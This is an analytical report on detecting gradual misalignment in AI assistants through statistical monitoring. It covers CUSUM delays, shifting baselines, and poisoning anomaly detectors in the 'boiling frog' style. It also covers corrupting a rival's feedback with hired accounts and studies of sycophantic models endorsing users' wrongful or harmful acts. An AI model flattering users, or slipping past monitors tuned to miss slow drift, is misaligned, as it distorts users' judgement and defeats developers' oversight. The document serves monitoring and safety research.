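Running an ordinary significance test every month doesn't avoid the problem, because at the 5% level, twelve independent tests have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing has changed. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a monitor that sends a model a fixed set of questions and accumulates the evidence using e-values, which are test statistics that allow continual checking.

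### Why a small change takes so long

CUSUM's expected delay is roughly

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\log(\text{average number of ratings between false alarms})}{D}$$

where D is the information per rating, meaning the average amount that one rating adds to the evidence after the change. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) gives the same expression as a lower limit on the delay of any method when false alarms are rare.

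For a small shift d in the average rating, the information per rating, D, is about d²/(2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of a single rating. Halving the shift cuts D to a quarter, so the detection delay quadruples.

The table applies this to an assistant that starts with 80% of its users satisfied. The CUSUM threshold is 13.8, the natural logarithm of a million, which keeps false alarms at least a million ratings apart on average. The last column is for a single comparison between users of an old version and users of a new one, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall.

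| Fall in satisfied users | Information per rating | Ratings until a CUSUM alarm | Ratings per group in a single comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.10 | 130 | 63 |
| 5 points | 0.0074 | 1,900 | 1,000 |
| 1 point | 0.00031 | 45,000 | 25,000 |
| 0.5 points | 0.000078 | 178,000 | 100,000 |

The single comparison needs a difference of about 2.8 standard errors, which gives

$$n \approx 2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 \times \left(\frac{2.8}{d}\right)^2$$

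This treats both groups' ratings as equally variable. Ratings vary more at 60%, and allowing for that raises the first figure from 63 to 79 but hardly changes the last.

A threshold of 13.8 is stricter than necessary for small changes. A threshold tuned to allow exactly one false alarm per million ratings would detect a one-point fall after about 15,000 ratings and a half-point fall after about 44,000. Halving the shift then nearly triples the delay instead of quadrupling it. The quadrupling rule becomes accurate only as false alarms become extremely rare.

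A small developer whose product is used 1,000 times a day, with users rating 1% of those uses, collects ten ratings a day. It could gather enough for the 20-point comparison in about two weeks, but gathering enough for the half-point comparison would take 55 years. ChatGPT reportedly asked users to choose between answers millions of times a day, so it could collect that many responses in a few hours.

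Having enough ratings helps less if the monitor is designed to detect the wrong size of change. With the monitor built for a fall to 60%, the subtractions still outweigh the additions after a half-point fall, so the total keeps returning to zero. It climbs steadily only once satisfaction drops below about 71%, which would take more than 18 months at half a point a month. With thousands of ratings a day, a chance run of dissatisfied ratings would probably set off the alarm within a year, but still months later than a monitor designed for small changes would. More elaborate versions of CUSUM test for many sizes of change at once, but they need more computation.

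### A decline that keeps growing

Gradual misalignment keeps growing after it begins. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) studies changes of this kind, such as a new wave of infections in a pandemic. Each observation carries more information about the change than the last, and the detector raises an alarm roughly when the accumulated information reaches the logarithm of the allowed time between false alarms.

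Suppose each monthly update lowers satisfaction by half a point, starting from 80%. With the same threshold of 13.8, a monitor set to detect this pattern would take the following time to raise an alarm.

| Ratings a day | Time until the alarm | Total fall by then |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 18 days | 0.5 points |
| 1,000 | 63 days | 1.5 points |
| 100 | about 5 months | 3 points |
| 10 | nearly 12 months | 6 points |

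With a thousandth of the ratings, detection takes only about 20 times as long. With ten ratings a day, a single half-point fall would take decades to detect, but a decline that continued at that rate would be detectable within a year.

Changes that fade are harder to catch. Liang and colleagues show that detection can fail altogether if the difference shrinks too quickly, because evidence then accumulates too slowly. A fault that later updates undo might never trigger an alarm, even if users put up with it for months.

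These figures assume that ratings are independent and that the monitor's baseline, meaning what the ratings would have been without the decline, is accurate. Either assumption may be wrong. One unhappy user can leave twenty ratings, which carry less information than ratings from twenty people. An inaccurate baseline is the bigger problem for large developers, because collecting more ratings can't correct it.

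### When the baseline moves

A monitor that keeps relearning what is normal can learn to accept a decline. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) showed this with detectors that look for attacks in internet traffic. These detectors learn normal behaviour from past data and flag departures from it, so an attacker who can influence that data can teach the detector to overlook a later attack.

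An earlier abstract from the same group, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), reports results for a detector on Abilene, a backbone network with 12 main nodes. With clean training data, the detector missed 4% of attacks. When the attacker added about 10% to the traffic on the targeted links during the training week, the detector missed 24%. In the "boiling frog" version, the attacker increased the traffic by about 5% a week for three weeks, and the detector then missed half of the attacks.

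The same weakness can affect a chatbot developer even without an attacker. If the developer compares each month's satisfaction only with the month before, it needs about 100,000 ratings from each month to reliably detect a decline of half a point a month.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a monitoring system that would probably miss a change spread over months. For more than four months, the system sent hourly requests to 189 commercial connections to AI models, from ten providers, and recorded the probabilities that each model gave to possible next pieces of text. This cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for a method that used questions from a knowledge exam. The paper concludes that undisclosed changes were pervasive. However, the system compared each day's readings with the previous day's and, to avoid false alarms from noisy connections, reported only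 jumps far outside the recent variation. A slow change would shift both days' readings almost equally, so the difference between them would probably be too small to report.

Keeping the first month's ratings as a permanent baseline creates the opposite problem, because people's standards can change. Voters on Chatbot Arena became about 1.7 points a month more likely to reject answers from unchanged models, more than three times the monthly decline in this example. Xie (2026) adds in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that prompts, users and the documents a chatbot searches can change too. An alarm shows only that the system has departed from its reference conditions, so even a large developer that measures the departure very precisely may not know whether its model got worse.

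### What a controlled test can resolve

Asking a fixed set of questions removes some of this uncertainty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, from October 2026, describes a test that uses 30 questions, each worded in six ways, to measure whether a model seeks more resources or influence than its task requires. The smallest shift the test could reliably detect was about 3 points at best, and about 6 to 11 points for models whose answers varied more.

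A decline of half a point a month would take at least six months to reach the smallest of these limits. Detecting it after one month would require roughly 1,200 questions, because halving the smallest detectable shift takes four times as many questions. A better AI judge would barely help, since most of the noise came from the tested models.

Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, also found variation in unchanged models. When GPT-4o mini was given the same prompt repeatedly, the number of distinct answers averaged 24% of the number of runs, even on the setting meant to minimise randomness. Many of the differences may have been harmless rewordings, so a monitor that counted every change in wording would exaggerate the drift.

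Combining many questions into one score can hide a serious change. In the instrument's preliminary run, a model trained on harmful medical advice moved by only 2.6 points on the combined score for seven kinds of behaviour, which was within the noise, but it became about 18 points worse on resource-seeking.

Detecting a change in the rate of a rare failure takes many more replies. Distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model, according to the paper's calculation. The drift in its experiments was created deliberately in two small models, and updates by a commercial provider weren't tested.

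### How often no alarm goes off

Records of real failures are only weak evidence of how often developers miss slow changes. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classified 19 of 36 public incidents (53%) as silent, meaning that no monitoring alert fired and somebody found the problem weeks to months later through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. But one of its examples, a change in GPT-4 in March 2023, came to light after about a week.

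Only four of the 36 incidents involved drift in a model, and two of those were silent. Another five were failures of the measuring system, which Bajaj treats as silent by definition. Without those five, the share of incidents that were silent falls to 45%. The sources also include the inquiry into Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting software, which dates from 1999 and is unrelated to language models.

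Bajaj labelled the incidents alone. A second engineer, who had written one of the papers Bajaj cites, checked 20 cases and agreed with Bajaj's label for the type of failure in all of them, but didn't check whether the failures were silent. The median time to detection was 2 hours for infrastructure faults and 120 hours for model drift. That order is consistent with detection theory, but each median is based on seven cases or fewer.

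### What the delay costs

Suppose an assistant answers a million requests a day. A faulty update lowers the share of answers that satisfy users from 80% to 60%, and the developer withdraws it after one day. The update causes 200,000 more answers that don't satisfy users.

Now suppose that satisfaction falls by half a point at the start of each month and the developer does nothing for a year. With 30-day months, the decline spoils 150,000 answers in the first month, 300,000 in the second and 1.8 million in the twelfth. The total is

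$$150{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 12) = 11.7 \text{ million}$$

That is about 58 times as many as in the sudden failure, although satisfaction never falls by more than 6 points.

Most of this difference comes from the assumption that the decline lasts a year. It takes 35 days for the slow decline to spoil more answers than the one-day failure. If users rate 1% of answers and the developer has a sound baseline, the CUSUM monitor raises an alarm after 18 days, when the decline has spoiled about 90,000 answers. If users rate only 0.1%, the alarm comes after 63 days and about 500,000 spoiled answers. If the sudden failure lasted five days, as OpenAI's April 2025 update did, the slow decline would take 95 days to spoil more answers.

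The damage continues after an alarm because the developer still has to find and fix the cause. After OpenAI first measured an increase in its models' mentions of goblins, it took about four months to retire the personality that caused it.

Counting spoiled answers treats every bad answer as equally harmful. The one-day failure would do more harm than the full year of slow decline if each answer it spoiled did more than about 59 times as much harm as one spoiled by the decline. That could happen if the sudden failure led a coding assistant to delete customers' files while the slow decline only made cover letters less useful. Withdrawing the update would stop further deletions, but it wouldn't restore work that customers hadn't backed up. Slow declines can also do irreversible harm, for example if medical advice gradually becomes less cautious.

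For severe failures, a developer therefore has to look for the particular harm rather than wait for average satisfaction to fall. If one use in 10,000 deletes a customer's files, average satisfaction falls by at most 0.01 points, but the assistant harms 100 customers a day.

### Why finding the cause is harder

Finding the cause of a change in an assistant takes more evidence than noticing the change, because it means ruling out every other explanation. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists several ways a provider might have changed a model, including further training, new system instructions, and compressing the model so that it costs less to run. An outsider may be able to tell that the model's outputs have changed without knowing which of these happened.

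A developer has better records, and CUSUM can help narrow the search. The last time its running total was zero is an estimate of when the change began. This estimate may point to one update after a large failure, but it can be off by many thousands of ratings after a faint change. At 10,000 ratings a day and one release every five hours, as at Cursor, that error could span many releases.

A developer that keeps old versions can search more directly. If one of twelve updates caused a failure, the developer can test a version from the middle of the series to find out which half contains the fault, then repeat until it finds the update, which takes at most four rounds. But if each update lowered satisfaction by half a point, both halves of the series would contain a 3-point decline, and no single update would be responsible.

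Even after developers find a faulty update, they may not know what went wrong. OpenAI suspected that several changes had combined to make GPT-4o sycophantic. If an update contains five changes that can interact, developers could include or exclude them in 32 combinations. Twelve such updates contain 60 changes, which form 1,770 pairs. Testing a change may mean retraining the model without it. Later versions may also have learned from the outputs of earlier ones, so removing the original cause from the latest update might not remove its effects.

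Tracing sabotage to a competitor would be even harder. If the developer has deleted old feedback to protect users' privacy, the evidence may no longer exist.

### Four ways to keep a point of comparison

Developers can preserve a point of comparison in several ways, and each leaves something out.

| Remedy | What it makes possible | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Dated snapshots | Customers can keep using a named version, and investigators can return to it | Changes to the software, instructions or servers around the model |
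| Frozen references | The developer can compare every new version with the same old one | Faults the old version already had, and behaviour outside the test |
| Long-running holdout groups | Some users stay on an old version for months, which reveals slow effects on behaviour | Small differences, and harm that neither group notices |
| Blind comparisons | People judge old and new answers without knowing which is which | Effects of long use, and consequences that appear later |

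Dated snapshots are useful only if the provider keeps them available, and a model can change while its name stays the same. Even an unchanged model can give different results on different equipment. In the October 2026 experiments, readings of one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers. The old and new versions should therefore run on the same equipment at the same time.

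Keeping a holdout group on the old version comes closest to showing whether flattery becomes tiresome or good advice proves useful over time. But each group may grow used to its own version and come to prefer it. Dissatisfied users may also leave, which makes their group look more satisfied. If the old version is less safe, keeping people on it raises an ethical problem too.

Small gaps also take a long time to detect with a holdout group. Suppose an assistant is used a million times a day, 1% of users stay on the old version, and users rate 1% of answers. The holdout group then produces 100 ratings a day. Detecting a steady one-point gap between this group and the much larger group on the new version would take about four months, while detecting a six-point gap would take four days.

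Blind comparisons partly avoid the problem of changing standards, because the same person judges both answers at the same time. They might not have caught the sycophancy in GPT-4o, since users in OpenAI's trial preferred the new version. They work better when the judges also have evidence about outcomes, such as which cover letters led to interviews.

A developer with few ratings could save a set of real requests, have both a frozen reference version and the new version answer them, and ask people which answer they prefer without telling them which version wrote it. If people chose the new version's answer 45% of the time instead of the 50% expected from equally good versions, about 800 independent comparisons would usually be enough to detect the difference.

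## Field evidence on the harm to users and to competing developers

Some answers please users but still harm them, and a count of the answers that dissatisfy users misses these. Flattering advice is the best-studied example. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI models give such advice and how it affects the people who receive it.

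### What flattering advice does to people

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, on prompts in which people describe something they have done or might do. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' average rate was 48% higher. Another 2,000 prompts came from Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. In a third set of prompts, the models endorsed 47% of the harmful, deceptive or illegal acts described.

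The Decoder describes a post by someone who hung their rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The top-voted human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o sided with the writer and called the intention to clean up "commendable".

The paper's headline figure is that models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This appears to be the average of the three results. It is probably a gap in percentage points, because one of those results is 51% and the Reddit readers it is compared with had a rate of zero, which rules out a relative increase. The figure also leaves out replies that didn't clearly take a side. A typical model took a side on only about 885 of the 3,027 ordinary advice questions, so users would see outright endorsement less often than the percentages suggest.

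The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person Reddit readers had blamed and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's actions. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a critical model.

After the real conversations, people who had talked to the flattering model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, an increase of 25%. They were 10% less willing to apologise or try to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts, where flattery raised people's sense of being right by 43% to 62% and lowered their willingness to make repairs by 21% to 28%. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% apologised or admitted fault after flattery, compared with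 75% after criticism. Telling people that the reply came from an AI model did not protect them, and neither did a neutral, machine-like tone.

Some of this harm falls on the other person in the quarrel, who may never have used the chatbot and so can't stop using it or give it a thumbs-down.

Each experiment covered a single reply or conversation and mostly measured what people intended to do. The experiments also had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. The results therefore can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism.

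### Why harmed users may stay

Participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They had more trust in the flattering model's competence and integrity, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Many described it as objective or fair when it had only repeated their view.

Users can leave a product because it is misaligned only if they recognise that it is. They dislike slow answers and broken code, so they can punish a developer for them. But people in these experiments preferred the model that distorted their judgement, so given a choice between two assistants, many would have left the critical one.

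Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem. Their evidence supports this for first impressions, but people might learn from months of use. The public's mockery of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o also showed that people's tolerance for flattery has a limit.

### Who gains and who loses among developers

Suppose three companies sell assistants that help with cover letters. The first trains its assistant on return visits, and the assistant drifts towards praise. A rival uses hired accounts to corrupt the second company's feedback, so that company's letters get worse. The third company's assistant continues to give honest criticism while its competitors flatter.

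The sabotaged company loses in both the short and the long run. Its users get letters they like less, which gives them a reason to leave that flattered users don't have. But the saboteur wouldn't necessarily win them. Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026 for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of them, Gemini for 25% and Claude for 7%. If users left a company with a 58% share and joined its competitors in proportion to their market shares, a saboteur with a 7% share would get only about a sixth of them. The saboteur would also bear the whole cost of the attack and the risk of being caught.

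The drifting company gains in the short run because praise brings better ratings and more return visits. Some of its new customers come from the honest company. OpenAI's "Code Orange" suggests that developers feel this pressure. The honest company could win those customers back in the long run if they discover that they are getting fewer interviews because of the praise. If they never discover this, or come to prefer praise, the drifting company keeps its lead.

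Nobody seems to have measured which of these happens with AI assistants. The closest evidence comes from search engines and social networks, where companies have run experiments long enough for users to learn.

### How Google measured what its users learned

Google can earn more today by showing more ads, but people who see too many poor ones may learn to ignore them all. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured this effect. One group of users saw a changed set of ads, typically for about three months, while another group saw the usual ones. Google then showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked had to come from what users had learned during the earlier months.

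To track the learning as it happened, Google also showed the changed ads each day to a new random group of users who otherwise saw the usual ads. Comparing this group with people who had seen the changed ads for weeks showed how much the longer exposure had changed the second group's behaviour.

People's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level that depended on the quality of the ads they had seen. Google responded by roughly halving the number of ads on its mobile search pages over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this benefited both users and the business.

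The same kind of curve shows how a short test can mislead. If a change has an immediate effect a and a learned effect that eventually reaches b, then

$$\text{effect after } t \text{ days} = a + b\left(1 - 2^{-t/h}\right)$$

where h is the number of days it takes for half of the learning to happen. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, put this at around a month for the effect of ranking changes on how many people use a social network each day. Suppose flattery raises use by 1% immediately, but experience eventually lowers it by 2%. With h at 30 days, a two-week A/B test would show a gain of about 0.45%. The gain would disappear after a month, and the company would end up 1% worse off. Most A/B tests in the industry last two weeks or less.

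### When less use now means more use later

Sigerson and colleagues collected the experiences of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. At several companies, an early result had later reversed or weakened.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent fewer notifications | Time spent fell | After a year, it was higher than in the comparison group |
| YouTube ranked tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks | After three months, it was higher than in the comparison group |
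| Facebook removed some quality measures, including one against clickbait, from its ranking for some users | Posts viewed rose by about 0.4% after a month | After two years, these users were less active |
| Bing deliberately made its search results worse | People worked harder to refine their searches | They gradually came back less often |
| Pinterest introduced badges | Daily users rose by 7% | The gain shrank to 2.5% |

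*Analytics at Meta* (2023) reports that usage fell during the notification test, but the team kept it running for a year on a hunch, and "little by little Facebook usage started inching back up". If the team had stopped the test when usage was down, the result could have misleadingly supported the opposing view.

The experts thought such reversals were rare, and that published accounts overstate how common they are because they make better stories. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But two months may be too short to reveal a reversal. In Facebook's test of removing quality measures, the misleading gain remained after one month, and the known reversal was found in a measurement two years later. Companies also tend to stop tests early when the results are very bad, so there are few long records of harmful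 changes.

Reversals were more common when companies changed how heavily they weighted content quality. Making an assistant more flattering is arguably such a change, so the low overall rate of reversals is less reassuring than it seems.

An honest company still can't ignore what users respond to. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes reports from several platforms that people given a mainly chronological feed used the product less for months or years. In one set of 2020 experiments, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. The companies that gained from giving up some early engagement had mostly kept engagement in their ranking and added a measure of quality.

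An A/B test can also mislead when nobody's tastes or habits change. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) shows with a simulation that a change can keep more users during a test but fewer in the long run. Suppose an assistant has 100 regular users, of whom 95% return each month, and 100 casual users, of whom 40% return. Flattery changes these rates to 93% and 46%. After one month the company has kept 139 users instead of 135, so the test looks like a success. After a year it has kept 42 instead of 54, because nearly all the casual users have left with or without the flattery, and the small extra monthly loss of regular users has built up.

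### How far this carries over to AI assistants

Sigerson and colleagues say only that a similar problem "may exist for chatbots". The biggest difference between ads and chatbots is probably how quickly people discover a bad result. Someone who clicks on a poor ad sees the mistake within seconds and can learn from many such clicks, but someone who follows flattering advice may lose a friend months later and blame the friend. The analogy is therefore stronger for a coding assistant, whose mistakes often cause visible errors, than for an assistant that gives personal advice.

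The older experiments also compared groups of users within one company's product, so they show whether people used Facebook or Google less, but not whether they switched to a competitor. A search user who learns to ignore ads may keep using Google, whereas a job applicant who stops trusting an assistant can use a different one for the next letter.

Most of these experiments also tested a single change, while gradual misalignment consists of many small ones. Users might learn about a constant fault within months but keep adjusting to one that grows. Sigerson and colleagues list experiments on changing products as an unsolved problem, because it is hard to tell which update caused which part of the effect.

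A website that sells ads earns more when people stay longer, but a chatbot subscriber who talks for twice as long pays the same fee and costs more to serve. A subscription company therefore has less reason to want long conversations, though it still wants people to renew.

### What market shares can say about lost users

If misalignment drove users away, the loss might appear in AI assistants' market shares. However, estimates of ChatGPT's share depend heavily on what analysts count (Fortune, 2026; Sensor Tower, 2026; PPC Land, 2026; EconoTimes, *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions*, 2026).

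| What analysts counted | Date | ChatGPT's share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| App use | Early 2026 | 45.3%, down from 69.1% in January 2025 | Fortune |
| Different people using the app or website | March 2026 | Below 50% for the first time | Sensor Tower |
| Website traffic | May 2026 | 52.7%, down from 76.4% a year earlier | PPC Land |
| Visits to the websites and apps of six chatbots | September 2026 | Over 81% | EconoTimes |

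A falling share doesn't necessarily mean fewer users. According to The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* (2026), visits to generative AI websites grew by 70% in a year. If the whole market grew by that much while ChatGPT's share fell from 76.4% to 52.7%, visits to ChatGPT would still have risen by about 17%.

Even a real loss would have many possible causes. EconoTimes reports that the number of ChatGPT sessions stopped growing in July 2025 and stayed largely flat for a year. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, so the stall could have come from people who were tired of flattery or from people who missed it. Gemini also benefited from its place among Google's other products. Sensor Tower found that many people uninstalled ChatGPT after OpenAI signed a contract with the US Department of Defense (The American Bazaar, 2026). None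 of these explanations requires the model to have become worse for its users.

People can also stop trusting an assistant for one purpose but keep using it for others. Someone who stops asking ChatGPT for relationship advice but still asks it for recipes counts as a user. In Zou's survey, Claude was the main assistant for 33% of coding tasks but had a 7% share overall, so people choose different assistants for different work.

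Estimates of how many people use more than one assistant range from 14% to 82%. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) found that 82% had used at least two in the past six months, but its respondents came mainly from technology forums. Zou found that four in five users had tried a second assistant and 43% relied on different ones for different tasks. Apptopia (2026) counted only people who regularly used an app, and found that 14% of American users had more than one.

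People who start using a second assistant may not be leaving the first. In an earlier update, Apptopia (2026) reported that the share of Claude users who also used ChatGPT rose from 58.3% in January to 65.8% in May. Some of Claude's growth may therefore have come from people who started using it alongside ChatGPT.

People who use two assistants are well placed to compare them. Some of those interviewed for *One Is Not Enough* (2026) used one model to check another's factual claims. This could expose an invented fact, but not flattery if both assistants flattered the user.

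Awan and colleagues conclude that switching costs are negligible. That may be true of opening a second account, but assistants also accumulate information about their users. One person in *One Is Not Enough* stayed with Gemini for his hobbies because it already had information about them, such as his love of birds, and giving Claude the same information would be "just too annoying". If an assistant declined slowly, someone like him might not leave until it had become much worse.

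An honest company also has to persuade people to try its product before they can discover that it serves them better. In Zou's survey, 76% of Claude's users ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of people who knew of it but didn't use it. The survey can't show whether using Claude increased trust or people who already trusted it were more likely to choose it. Since flattery also increases trust, high trust among a product's users is weak evidence that it serves their interests.

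### Firms that build on another company's model

Many businesses sell products that send their customers' requests to a model owned by another company. A recruitment website, for example, might use such a model to comment on applicants' cover letters. If the model's developer makes it more flattering, the website's comments become more flattering too, even though its staff have changed nothing.

Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, warn that an update by the provider can silently change how every part of such a product behaves. They work for the consultancy Thoughtworks and recommend that firms test continuously, not just before a release. They say that inadequate testing consistently costs more than proper testing, but give no figures for this.

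There appear to be no published measurements of how much money or how many customers such firms have lost through a provider's gradual changes. The technical risk is better established. For example, GPT-4 largely stopped showing its working on some questions in 2023, which would have broken any product that relied on that working. A firm would probably notice such a sudden failure, but it might miss a gradual change. If the comments on letters slowly became kinder, the website's ratings might even improve.

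The firm might then lose customers because fewer of them got interviews, while the developer saw only that users were more satisfied. Applicants who switched to a competing website could get the same flattery if both sites used the same model.

Such a firm may have an advantage over the developer in knowing what happened afterwards. A recruitment website can record which letters led to interviews, so it could notice that the advice had become less useful even while applicants' ratings were rising.
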